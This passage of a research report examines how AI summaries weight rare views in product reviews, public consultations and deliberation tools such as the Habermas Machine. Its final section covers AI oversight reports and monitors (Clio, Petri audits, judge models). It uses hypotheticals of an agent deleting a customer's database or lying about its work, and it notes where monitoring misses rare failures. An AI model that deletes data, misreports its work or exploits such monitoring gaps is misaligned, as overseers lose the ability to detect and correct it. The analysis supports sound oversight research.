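The Amazon complaints about smell and rusting lids meet both conditions. The unusual arguments about tariffs do not, because each person reasoned differently and the arguments share no obvious label.

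The Canadian responses show why a clear label may not be enough to get a view into a summary. In the education cluster that the summary covered worst, people raised two objections that are easy to name, data exploitation and corporate control of educational technology. But they also questioned whether AI belonged in education at all, and that answer does not easily fit in a summary about how to build AI skills. Skeptics who discussed AI in the classroom, and so stayed closer to the question, had almost full coverage.

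This hypothesis is tentative because it comes from the same cases it explains, and it doesn't explain why Amazon's summary left out the backpack's cheap straps. The Amazon and consultation findings also come from different systems and measures, so part of the contrast might disappear if researchers applied one measure to both.

### How to test it

A proper test would take one set of opinions and vary how common a view is independently of how much it stands out. The two are hard to separate in real collections because people often develop a standard phrase for a common problem, which makes it easier to name.

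The design could follow *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers asked language models to choose between two groups, and varied both the amount of evidence about each group and the share of that evidence that was positive. With equal amounts of evidence, the models favored the group with the higher positive share in seven of eight settings. When that group had less evidence, they favored the other group in seven of eight. The researchers could see that the models were able to use proportions, but often gave more weight to the amount of evidence, only because they varied the two separately.

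For opinions, researchers could start with 1,000 real comments on one subject and replace some of them so that a chosen view appears in 0.5, 2, 10 or 40 percent of the set. In one version, every added comment would name the view in the same short phrase. In the other, the added comments would make the same point at the same length but in loose, varied language, and human readers would confirm that the meaning had not changed. The researchers would also vary whether the added comments accept or reject the question's premise.

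That makes 16 combinations. With 50 summaries for each, the test would need 800 summaries per view, each written with the comments in a new random order. Researchers would record whether each summary mentions the view, how much space the view gets and how common the wording suggests it is. They should repeat the test with several views, and compare summaries written in one pass with summaries written in batches.

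If the hypothesis is right, the clearly named view will often appear even at a base rate of 0.5 percent, and will take up nearly as much space as it does at 40 percent. The loosely worded version will rarely appear at 2 percent, and either version will be less likely to appear if it rejects the premise. If the two versions appear equally often at every base rate, ease of naming is not the cause. If they differ only when the model works in batches, the threshold for entering a batch summary is probably the cause.

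## What do readers conclude about how common a view is?

A summary that gives a rare complaint too much weight misleads only readers who assume that emphasis reflects how common the complaint is. A shopper who has noticed that product summaries nearly always include a drawback might read "some customers had trouble with the rules" and correctly guess that few did. A summary with accurate numbers can also mislead readers if they remember one vivid example better than the numbers. Much of the evidence on what readers infer comes from experiments on news and expert opinion that predate AI summaries.

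### Words such as "some" and "many"

Logically, "some customers complained" is true whether 1 percent or 99 percent did. Readers usually take it to mean less than most, because a writer who knew that most customers had complained would probably have written "most". But that still leaves anything from a few customers to about half. If only 1 percent complained, a shopper who takes "some" to mean 5 percent overestimates the share fivefold, and one who takes it to mean 30 percent overestimates it thirtyfold, although both have understood the sentence.

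The meaning of "many" also depends on what readers expect. Most people would call 3 percent of a kettle's buyers many if those buyers got an electric shock, but few if they complained about the color. A published scale like the Scottish analysts', in which "many" started at 16 percent of respondents, helps only readers who look it up.

When a language model writes the summary, readers' impression of how common a complaint is depends on how common it must be before the model writes "some" and how common readers assume "some" means. Errors at these two steps could cancel out or add up, so testing the model's wording alone can't show what readers will believe.

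Readers may overestimate how common a view is even when told that few people hold it. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, cites earlier research on news articles that quoted experts on both sides of an issue. Describing one expert as among the few who disagreed did not fully correct readers' impression that experts were divided.

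### Individual cases and overall numbers

Journalists often illustrate a trend with individual cases, which communication researchers call exemplars. A report on unemployment might give the national rate and then follow one laid-off welder. According to Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013), exemplars influence people's own opinions, and their sense of what everyone else thinks, more than base rates do. Researchers call this the exemplification effect. Scherr and colleagues cite work including a 1994 study by Brosius and Bathelt, and note that people find exemplars easier to understand and remember.

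Statistics still had a substantial effect on people's judgments in *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000), although they affected attitudes only indirectly. The study kept the exemplars the same and varied the statistics, which supported the exemplars, contradicted them or were absent.

An AI summary that paraphrases complaints probably produces a weaker exemplification effect than a news story does, because a sentence like "Some customers report rust on the lids" describes no particular person or event. A quotation from someone who threw away a whole batch of jam would be closer to the examples in news stories. But readers of a product summary usually have no base rate to compare with the complaint.

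Telling readers that an example is unusual may not help much either. Koehler describes a 1980 experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Even those who knew the researchers had chosen the guard for being unusually cruel tended to generalize to other guards.

### When each side gets one comment

False balance means presenting two sides as comparable when most experts are on one of them. It can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022). Koehler wanted to know whether exact counts would prevent this.

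In three experiments, each with 184 to 281 participants after exclusions, people saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated its overall score out of 100. They did this for ten unnamed films, five that critics largely agreed were good and five mediocre ones that divided critics. Some participants saw only the counts, while others also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

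Participants who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good and mediocre films, although the excerpts should have made little difference because the counts already included both reviews. The table shows the gap between participants' average scores for the two groups of films.

| Experiment | Gap with counts only | Gap with counts and two opposing excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.4 points | 34.3 points |
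| Second | 33.2 points | 32.8 points |
| Third | 35.1 points | 30.5 points |

These differences are small, and the second is barely visible. After adjusting for how each person used the scale, Koehler found clearer effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest in the third experiment, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. This suggests that opposing comments have more influence when people read them closely.

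The excerpts had a much larger effect on how much critics seemed to agree. In the third experiment, participants who read opposing excerpts rated the critics' agreement at 2.53 on average, while those who saw only the counts rated it at 3.63, a difference of about one standard deviation. Some participants may have been thinking of the excerpts they had just read, which conflicted.

Koehler then tested 393 people on economic questions. Each person saw one statement and what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93 percent agreed and 2 percent disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules. The economists were split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38 percent agreeing and 36 percent disagreeing. Some participants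 also read one comment from each side.

The comments made economists seem less united on the questions where they largely agreed, but had little effect where they were divided. People who read the comments were less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus questions to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no significant difference to perceived agreement.

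However, the effect was weakest on the measure closest to a base rate. Koehler asked participants to rate how much the economists agreed, to estimate the chance that two randomly chosen economists would share an opinion, and to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement. The comments made participants' answers about united and divided panels significantly more similar on the first two measures but not on the third (p = 0.107). The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that opposing comments make a group seem divided than that they change people's estimates of how common a view is.

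A shopper could likewise read that four of 500 reviewers found a game hard to learn, remember that figure, and still feel that opinion was split, because the summary gave one sentence to praise and one to the complaint. Printing the number helps but may not undo the effect of the example beside it. The effect could be larger than in Koehler's study if a summary leaves out the numbers, since Koehler's participants had the exact figures on the same screen. It could also be smaller for product reviews, because people may give one unhappy customer less weight than one dissenting expert.

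This distortion may arise because two opposing comments make people think of two camps and move their estimates toward an even split. Koehler suggests testing this by showing comments in proportion to how common each opinion is. If that reduced the distortion, giving opinions proportional space would help readers even when a summary already states the correct numbers.

### Do AI summaries make opinion seem more evenly divided?

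*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI summary with 144 people who read simulated online discussions. One described the discussion in prose, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The prose summaries made polarized discussions seem more balanced than they were, and participants changed their own opinions less. Participants were more likely to move toward the majority view when they saw the percentages than when they read only the comments.

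The participants were in the US and GPT-4.5 generated the six discussions, according to *Narratives and Perspectives* (CHI 2026 map, 2026), a review of the paper. People might respond differently to real comments on a platform they use every day.

The result for percentages complicates the case for printing numbers, because a percentage can correct a reader's idea of how common a view is but also make the reader feel pressure to share it. A shopper may reasonably want to follow the majority, but an official reading a consultation summary might dismiss a sound objection because only 2 percent of people raised it.

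Of these findings, the prose result comes closest to directly measuring how AI summaries affect readers' sense of how common a view is. But a reader who calls a discussion balanced might mean that commenters split 60 to 40, or only that both sides argued well. A direct test would ask readers how many of every 100 commenters held a view and compare their answers with the true count.

*Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) offers a design for such a test. The experiment used several versions of a news article about carjacking, which varied in how distorted the individual cases were, from minimally to extremely, and in whether the base rate was precise or imprecise. An equivalent test of AI summaries would vary how prominent a complaint is and whether the summary uses "some customers" or "four of 500". Readers' estimates of how common the complaint is would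 show how much the number helps, and whether a prominent complaint still misleads people who have seen the number.

### Do distorted summaries change what people buy?

Distorted summaries can change what people say they would buy. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a model's summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading a review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. They were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more after reading a summary.

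According to the university's article, customers are 32 percent more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. This is misleading in two ways. The difference is 32 percentage points, so participants chose to buy about 62 percent more often. More importantly, the researchers tested only summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

Alessa and colleagues had earlier found such errors in about 4 percent of summaries of Amazon reviews. If all other summaries had no effect on purchases, the average increase would be a little over one percentage point. The most common error turned positive reviews neutral, which could reduce purchases, so the overall effect might be negative. The experiment compared distorted summaries with original reviews, not with accurate summaries, so some of the difference may come from reading a short summary instead of a full review.

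Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, separated the effects of a summary's tone and its position on the page. Their 278 participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the seller's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage. The researchers took real Amazon summaries and reversed their judgments by hand, so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features.

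The table gives the average change in attitude toward the summary's verdict, calculated from the published regression for someone with an average prior rating.

| Position of the summary | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.48 points | 0.30 points |
| After the reviews | 0.62 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries had about four to five times as much influence as positive ones. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because people who already liked a product after reading the seller's description could not raise their rating much further. Still, the result suggests that exaggerating complaints in a summary would hurt sales more than exaggerating praise would help them. Amazon puts its summaries before the reviews, where summaries had the most influence.

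Reading the reviews could partly correct the false impression a summary gave. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants moved more toward the reviews, which had about the same influence whether they came first or second. But many shoppers may never read the reviews. Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16 percent of cases, although it had changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 percent.

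These summaries were almost entirely positive or negative, so the experiment can't show how much one sentence about a rare complaint affects readers when it appears among several sentences of praise. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask participants how common they thought each complaint was. In the negative camera summary, "many" customers found the camera difficult to use and one found the menu clunky, so participants' estimates would have shown whether they noticed the difference. Some participants asked to see the distribution of ratings, which would have told them how common low ratings were.

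*Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?* (2025) uses data on 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024. It compares how purchases changed for products with and without a summary, a method called difference-in-differences. This can estimate the effect of adding summaries, but it can't separate the effects of accurate and distorted summaries without a measure of each summary's accuracy.

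A randomized experiment in *When AI Disclosure Backfires* comes closer. It ran on a car-selling platform in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025 and compared summaries that gave both positive and negative points with summaries that gave only positive ones. It also varied whether a label credited the summary to a human, to AI or to nobody, and some shoppers saw no summary. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, so buyers had more reason to read carefully than someone choosing garbage bags. But if fewer people bought a car after reading about its drawbacks, that wouldn't show that they overestimated how common the drawbacks were, because they might have judged this correctly and decided that the car wasn't worth the money.

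## How do AI tools for deliberation and consensus weigh minorities?

The summaries discussed so far describe what people already think. Some AI tools instead write a statement that a group can agree on. Suppose five neighbors discuss closing their street to cars. Three want the closure, one opposes it, and one would accept it if ambulances could still get through. A summary should report all three positions. A consensus statement might read, "We want a safer street that emergency vehicles can always reach." All five could sign it because it doesn't say whether to close the street.

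That omission is deliberate, and the neighbors know what is missing. But a council official who mistakes the sentence for a summary would not learn that three of the five neighbors wanted a closure, or that anyone opposed it. A consensus tool can therefore treat a minority fairly during the discussion and still mislead outsiders about how many people hold each view.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

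The best-known tool of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for a theory of how rational discussion leads to agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK.

In a typical session, about five people each write a private paragraph answering a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model turns the paragraphs into many candidate statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings as equally weighted ballots in a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements.

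The participants rank those candidates themselves. Each then writes a private critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques and the original opinions to draft revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to one another.

The election itself does not protect minorities. It uses the Schulze method, under which a candidate wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others, so three people in a group of five can decide the result if they rank the candidates alike. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers could choose a rule that amplifies minorities. Researchers working on a predecessor of the system tried a rule that considered only the most dissenting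 participant.

Tessler and colleagues compared the tool with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and assigning one member of each group to mediate. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the tool's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The tool's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

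Another 155 people, who were not in the groups, rated the statements. They thought the tool captured the majority's view slightly better than the mediators did. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarized the opinions fairly. So the tool won higher approval without visibly representing minorities any worse than the mediators did, but the mediators were amateurs and may not have represented minorities well either.

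### How much weight did minorities get?

Such ratings can't show whether a minority got more or less than its share, so Tessler and colleagues also estimated this from the text. They converted each opinion and each group statement into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. For each question, they found the line through this space that runs from disagreement to agreement, and measured where each text fell on it. They then modeled each group statement as a mixture of the two sides:

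position of the statement = w × position of the minority + (1 − w) × position of the majority

The weight w is the minority's influence on the statement. The statement is proportional if w equals the minority's share of the group.

Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight in the first statements was also 0.29, but after the critiques it rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share. If the majority is at +1 on a line and the minority is at −1, a proportional statement would fall at 0.42 and a revised one at 0.28, still closer to the majority.

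This is the clearest measured case of over-weighting in a deliberation tool, though the effect is small compared with that of a product summary that gives a third of its space to a complaint from under 1 percent of raters. The estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.03, so the true weight could plausibly be between about 0.30 and 0.42. A text's position on the line also explained only about two-fifths of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed or disagreed.

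Vague wording could account for some of the increase. A statement that takes no clear side would probably fall near the middle of the line, and the formula would count that as extra weight for the minority even if the statement included none of the minority's arguments. The method can't distinguish such a statement from one that sets out both positions.

The estimates also come from small groups and from Chinchilla, a language model that the designers now call dated. They may not hold for larger groups or newer models.

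### Is the extra weight a fault?

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals mostly to the majority, which leaves the minority with more to criticize, and that the revision answers the minority's objections. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. Minorities were too small to produce those figures alone, so at least about half of the majority must have preferred the revision too. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that ignored them, so participants were not simply choosing the newer text.

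If the purpose is agreement, giving objections extra weight is reasonable, because a headcount doesn't show how much is at stake for each person. The neighbor who opposes the street closure might use a wheelchair and need a car at the door, and the other four could sensibly give that objection more than a fifth of the statement. But the tool doesn't check whether an objection is sound. It also relies on people writing sincerely, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper, so someone might gain influence by exaggerating an objection.

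If an official uses the statement to learn what the group thinks, the extra weight is an error because it makes the minority look larger than it is.

Opinions with more influence on the text did not necessarily gain more supporters. Participants disagreed at the start of about 77 percent of the 1,047 discussions. Depending on the set of groups, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. In one set, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions, without a group statement, did not move closer together.

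The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved toward the majority. This result makes repetition of the majority view a less likely cause, but it doesn't establish what changed people's minds.

The majority in a small group may also be a minority in the wider population. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from a minority of 39 percent to a narrow majority of 51 percent.

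### Does the tool manufacture consensus?

Critics argue that a system designed to maximize endorsement can produce agreement that means little. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that such a system could become a "consensus machine". He notes that the researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. The tool may find wording everyone accepts without resolving the underlying conflict.

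Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overemphasizes agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. The developers also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which probably excluded some of the disputes where agreement is hardest to reach. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a critic named Volpe objects to the name, arguing that Habermas did not want deliberation organized around reaching consensus.

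A group can also agree on a conclusion without sharing any reasoning. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, separates the two with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. People rate a list of arguments and rank a list of policies, both before and after they deliberate. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the arguments are and how similar their policy rankings are. Then

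index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two similarities)

The index is high when people agree about the policies as much, or as little, as they agree about the arguments. Two opponents can therefore score well if they understand what divides them.

Flechtner found only small gains on this index in 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five AI agents. Because no people took part, the result is weak evidence about a tool that drafts statements for people to judge. But researchers could use the same index to test whether the Habermas Machine's participants end up with shared reasoning or only shared wording.

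The designers reply that a group statement can report both what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues added that the statements are proposals for further discussion, and that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". They also reported that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

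The participants' answers partly support both sides. In 60 percent of cases, people said their view had not changed, which suggests that they could endorse a statement without giving up their own opinion. But in a third of cases, they said their original opinion still expressed their view better than the group's statement did, and someone who read only the statement would not know this. The tool is designed to favor statements that participants endorse, so it will describe disagreement only when they like statements that do.

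Larger groups could make this worse. The designers warn that maximizing endorsement among many people might produce short, bland statements. As a possible solution, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and merging the statements in two further rounds.

This has the same weakness as summarizing reviews in batches. With random seating, an objection that 20 of the 1,000 people share could appear in about 18 of the 100 statements if one objector at a table is enough to get it included. Otherwise, it could mostly disappear in the first round.

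### When does a minority get a statement of its own?

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of the same name that produces a short list of statements. The statements may contradict one another, so no single statement has to suit everyone. Each represents an equal share of the group. With 100 people and five statements, for example, each statement represents 20 people.

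The method builds the list in rounds. A language model searches for the statement that some group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, using ratings predicted from each person's survey answers. The program adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people predicted to like it most, and repeats the search among the other 80. It continues until everyone has a statement.

The aim is to satisfy balanced justified representation, a stricter form of the justified representation mentioned earlier. A list breaks this rule if at least 20 people would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher, and all of them rate their own assigned statement below that level. Five people who share a view therefore have no claim to a statement, however strongly they feel. A group of 20 can have a claim, but it fails if even one member's assigned statement reaches that level.

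Fish and colleagues proved that their process always satisfies the rule if the model makes no mistakes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. Real models make mistakes, however, and Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, calculated how much these mistakes weaken the guarantee. For example, if the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, the guarantee covers groups of 40 instead of 20, even if everything else works perfectly.

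In August 2024, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn 100 US residents' views on abortion into five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. This split broadly fits polling in which 63 percent of Americans say abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

The researchers then asked 100 new participants to rate the statements, and assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt.

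The researchers also looked for groups the list represented poorly. The largest they found was five people who would have preferred a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. Five is well below 20, so the list did not break the rule. But they checked only the statements on the single-prompt list, so they could have missed a larger group that wanted a statement not on that list.

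Those five people's view was left out because there were only five equal statements. If readers take each statement to represent a fifth of the group, giving those five people one would make their view seem four times as common as it was. A list of 20 statements would have room for their view, but fewer people would read it.

Another solution, from Boehmer and colleagues, is to let the statements differ in length. Their system, PROSE, in effect gives each person an equal number of words. With 80 people and a limit of 160 words, each person controls two words, so five people who agree can claim a ten-word statement. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the nine get nine-tenths of the space. Under a weaker rule, the two opinions could get equal space, which Boehmer and colleagues say could badly mislead readers.

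Asking a model to be proportional worked less well than PROSE. Boehmer and colleagues gave GPT-4o everyone's comments and told it to write a proportional list. They then tested 100 alternative statements for each of four collections of comments. Between 13 and 65 percent of the alternatives revealed a group that GPT-4o's list had failed, compared with 5 to 19 percent for PROSE. PROSE had an advantage in this test because the alternatives came from its own drafts, which it could already have used. GPT-4o also judged the results, and no human confirmed them.

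These tests reveal little about rare complaints. Three of the four collections were drug reviews, and the researchers evened out the ratings because the original mix was too lopsided to be a hard test. For example, more than 70 percent of an obesity drug's reviewers had given it 9 or 10 out of 10. Ordinary product summaries have to handle lopsided ratings like these.

### Do AI-written questions represent the people who asked them?

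In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) applied justified representation to real deliberative polls. In these polls, members of the public discuss a policy and propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time for only some of them. The researchers audited 12 panels, eight on US political reform and four on AI, comparing the questions that moderators had chosen with questions that GPT-4o wrote to summarize the proposals.

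Their score depends on the largest group whose members would all have been better served by the same alternative question:

score = size of that group ÷ (number of participants ÷ number of questions)

A score of 1 or more means that a group large enough to be entitled to a question did not get one. The table shows averages calculated from the published scores, and lower scores are better.

| Source of the questions | Eight panels with 48 to 65 participants | Four panels with 164 to 293 participants |
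|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Moderator's choice | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 lists | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 lists | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Program that chose participants' own questions | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The moderators' lists failed the test in six of the 12 panels. In the worst case, the moderator chose 11 questions for 293 participants, so a group of 27 was large enough to deserve one. About 60 people would have been better served by a question that the moderator left out.

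GPT-4o's average list scored worse than the moderator's in two panels, so De and colleagues' conclusion that AI-written lists "consistently outperform" the existing human process is too strong. A moderator who generates a single list also can't count on it being as good as the best of 100. In the larger panels, the program that chose from the participants' own questions scored about twice as well as even the best AI-written list. Much of the improvement therefore came from searching for a representative list, not from having a model write the questions.

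The scores rest on the assumption that people prefer questions closer in meaning to the one they proposed. The researchers could not ask the participants because the events were over. Moderators may also have had good reasons to choose differently, such as picking questions the experts could answer.

### What do votes add?

Polis, an online platform that has informed national policy in Taiwan and Australia, shows directly how common a view is among participants. They submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. A minority that votes together can therefore show up as its own group, with a count for each statement it supports. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that Polis maps disagreement, while the Habermas Machine writes a single consensus statement.

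The counts may cover only part of the group, because people may vote on only some of the statements. Votes on separate statements can also miss people's reasons, as Tessler and colleagues argued in 2026. Someone who votes against a proposed bus lane might oppose all bus lanes or might want this one on a different road.

Language models can add written summaries to the votes. In 2023, Small and colleagues discussed the opportunities and risks of using language models with Polis but, according to Fish and colleagues, did not propose a specific method of summarizing or test one systematically. Google's Jigsaw has since released Sensemaking, a set of open-source tools that summarize large conversations like those on Polis and identify common ground. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) support using AI this way but warn that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority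 views.

One of the four collections Boehmer and colleagues used came from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE did better there than GPT-4o with a single prompt. Five percent of the alternative statements revealed a neglected group for PROSE, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o. But PROSE worked from 41 people's comments, not their votes, so this test doesn't show whether a model can keep a summary consistent with the vote counts.

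Votes make a summary easier to check, as long as it keeps to the statements people voted on. Suppose 60 percent of participants support a new bus lane and 55 percent support lower fares. A model might combine these results and write that most people want a bus lane and lower fares, but as few as 15 percent might want both. Anyone checking the sentence would need the individual votes, because the two totals don't show how many people support both.

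## Can overseers rely on AI summaries of how AI systems behave?

AI companies and safety testers also have more text than anyone can read, in their case records of what AI systems did. Every chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, and so does every session of an agent, a model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a web browser. Models now condense these transcripts into oversight reports for the people who supervise a system. A supervisor who reads that an agent "sometimes" deletes files can't tell how often, just as a shopper who reads that "some customers" found a game hard can't tell how many, but more is at stake for the supervisor.

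### Where the reports come from

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use its Claude models. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, a model summarizes each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and description. Staff see a map of the groups and their sizes. The frequencies come from counting the conversations in each group, and the models write only the text. One group's count can still understate how common a behavior is, because several groups may describe the same behavior.

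Raters judged 96 percent of Clio's summaries accurate in a check of 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half from those that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The main error was that, in long conversations on several topics, the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. A conversation about a tax form, a cake recipe and picking a lock might therefore be counted only under lock-picking.

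A second Anthropic system, described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), monitors customers who let Claude operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that breaks down the types of use, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

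Raters found 96 percent of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98 percent complete enough. But a claim about how often a user did something would appear in the second-stage report, whose quality Sumers and colleagues call "harder to measure". They found these reports highly reliable in practice but published no score.

Their reviewers could check how common a behavior was. If a report seemed to show a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample is better evidence of frequency, because the model chose the cited cases to illustrate its point. But if a user does something in 1 percent of interactions, a random sample of 30 will miss it about three times in four. And if a report left out a violation, reviewers had no reason to look for it.

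Researchers who study agents can use Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce. Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as the main workflow (*Search and Clustering*). Instead, a coding agent now drafts an analysis plan. According to Transluce, in a common type of plan, a model applies the same written question to each transcript separately, and a later step groups the answers. Users can then count the labels with Transluce's database queries. The count is exact, but the labels may be wrong, and their accuracy depends on the question and model each user chooses.

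In one of its sample prompts, Transluce tells the agent to keep dividing groups of transcripts until it reaches a "sufficiently actionable and prevalent insight". This makes sense for fixing an agent's most common failures, but it would be a poor instruction for finding the one session in which the agent did something dangerous.

In an automated behavioral audit, testers stage the situations themselves. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for these audits, in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, and a third version followed. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a joint project with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

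Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Developers publish such results in system cards, the long documents released with new models. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of one of these cards, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored them on roughly 30 kinds of behavior. Anthropic explains that the judge models also pass the most concerning transcripts to human reviewers. The transcripts that people read are therefore far from typical.

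### One case in 100,000

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database in one session out of 100,000. Under Proportional Representation, a summary would give that session no space. Overseers still need to know about it, because one such deletion can do more damage than thousands of clumsy answers. They also need to know that it happened in only one of 100,000 sessions. Saying that the agent "sometimes deletes databases" would be true, but it would make a single failure sound like a recurring one.

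An oversight report has to decide separately whether to mention an act and how common to say it is, though a product summary can often combine these decisions. The first should depend on the act's severity, and the second on a count. If the report omits a severe act, nobody will open the transcript. But if it overstates how often the act occurs, a team may spend weeks retraining a model because of one broken tool and have less time for problems that recur.

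Clio is better at finding patterns across many conversations than at finding rare ones. To protect privacy, it ordinarily discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic's safety staff run it without those limits, but Tamkin and colleagues still consider it unsuitable for finding rare patterns, "such as a single example of extreme misuse". It works best when the number of similar conversations is itself the evidence. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation.

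The system that Sumers and colleagues describe flagged a much rarer act, trying to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover such attempts.

Even with a correct rate, overseers need to know how heavily a system is used and what causes a rare failure to judge how much it matters. A failure that occurs in 0.01 percent of sessions will appear about once in a test of 10,000 sessions, but about 1,000 times a week in a service with 10 million weekly sessions. If 200 failures all come from one customer's faulty setup, that setup needs repair, but if they are spread across many customers, the model probably has a tendency to fail in that way.

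### How an accurate judge inflates a rare behavior

Using a judge model to count behaviors avoids vague words, but it can greatly exaggerate how common a rare behavior is. Suppose an agent lies about its work in 200 of 100,000 transcripts (0.2 percent), and the judge catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The judge would flag 1,178 transcripts, nearly six times the true number.

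Of 100,000 transcripts, 200 contain a lie, and the judge flags 180 of those. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 honest transcripts. In total it flags 1,178 transcripts, or 1.18 percent, which is nearly six times the true rate of 0.2 percent. Only 15 percent of the flags are correct, even though the judge classifies about 99 percent of all transcripts correctly.

The size of the error depends on how common the behavior is. The table applies the same judge to four different base rates.

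| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Reported rate ÷ true rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 0.9 | 96% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 1.4 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% | 5.9 | 15% |
| 0.02% | 1.02% | 51 | 2% |

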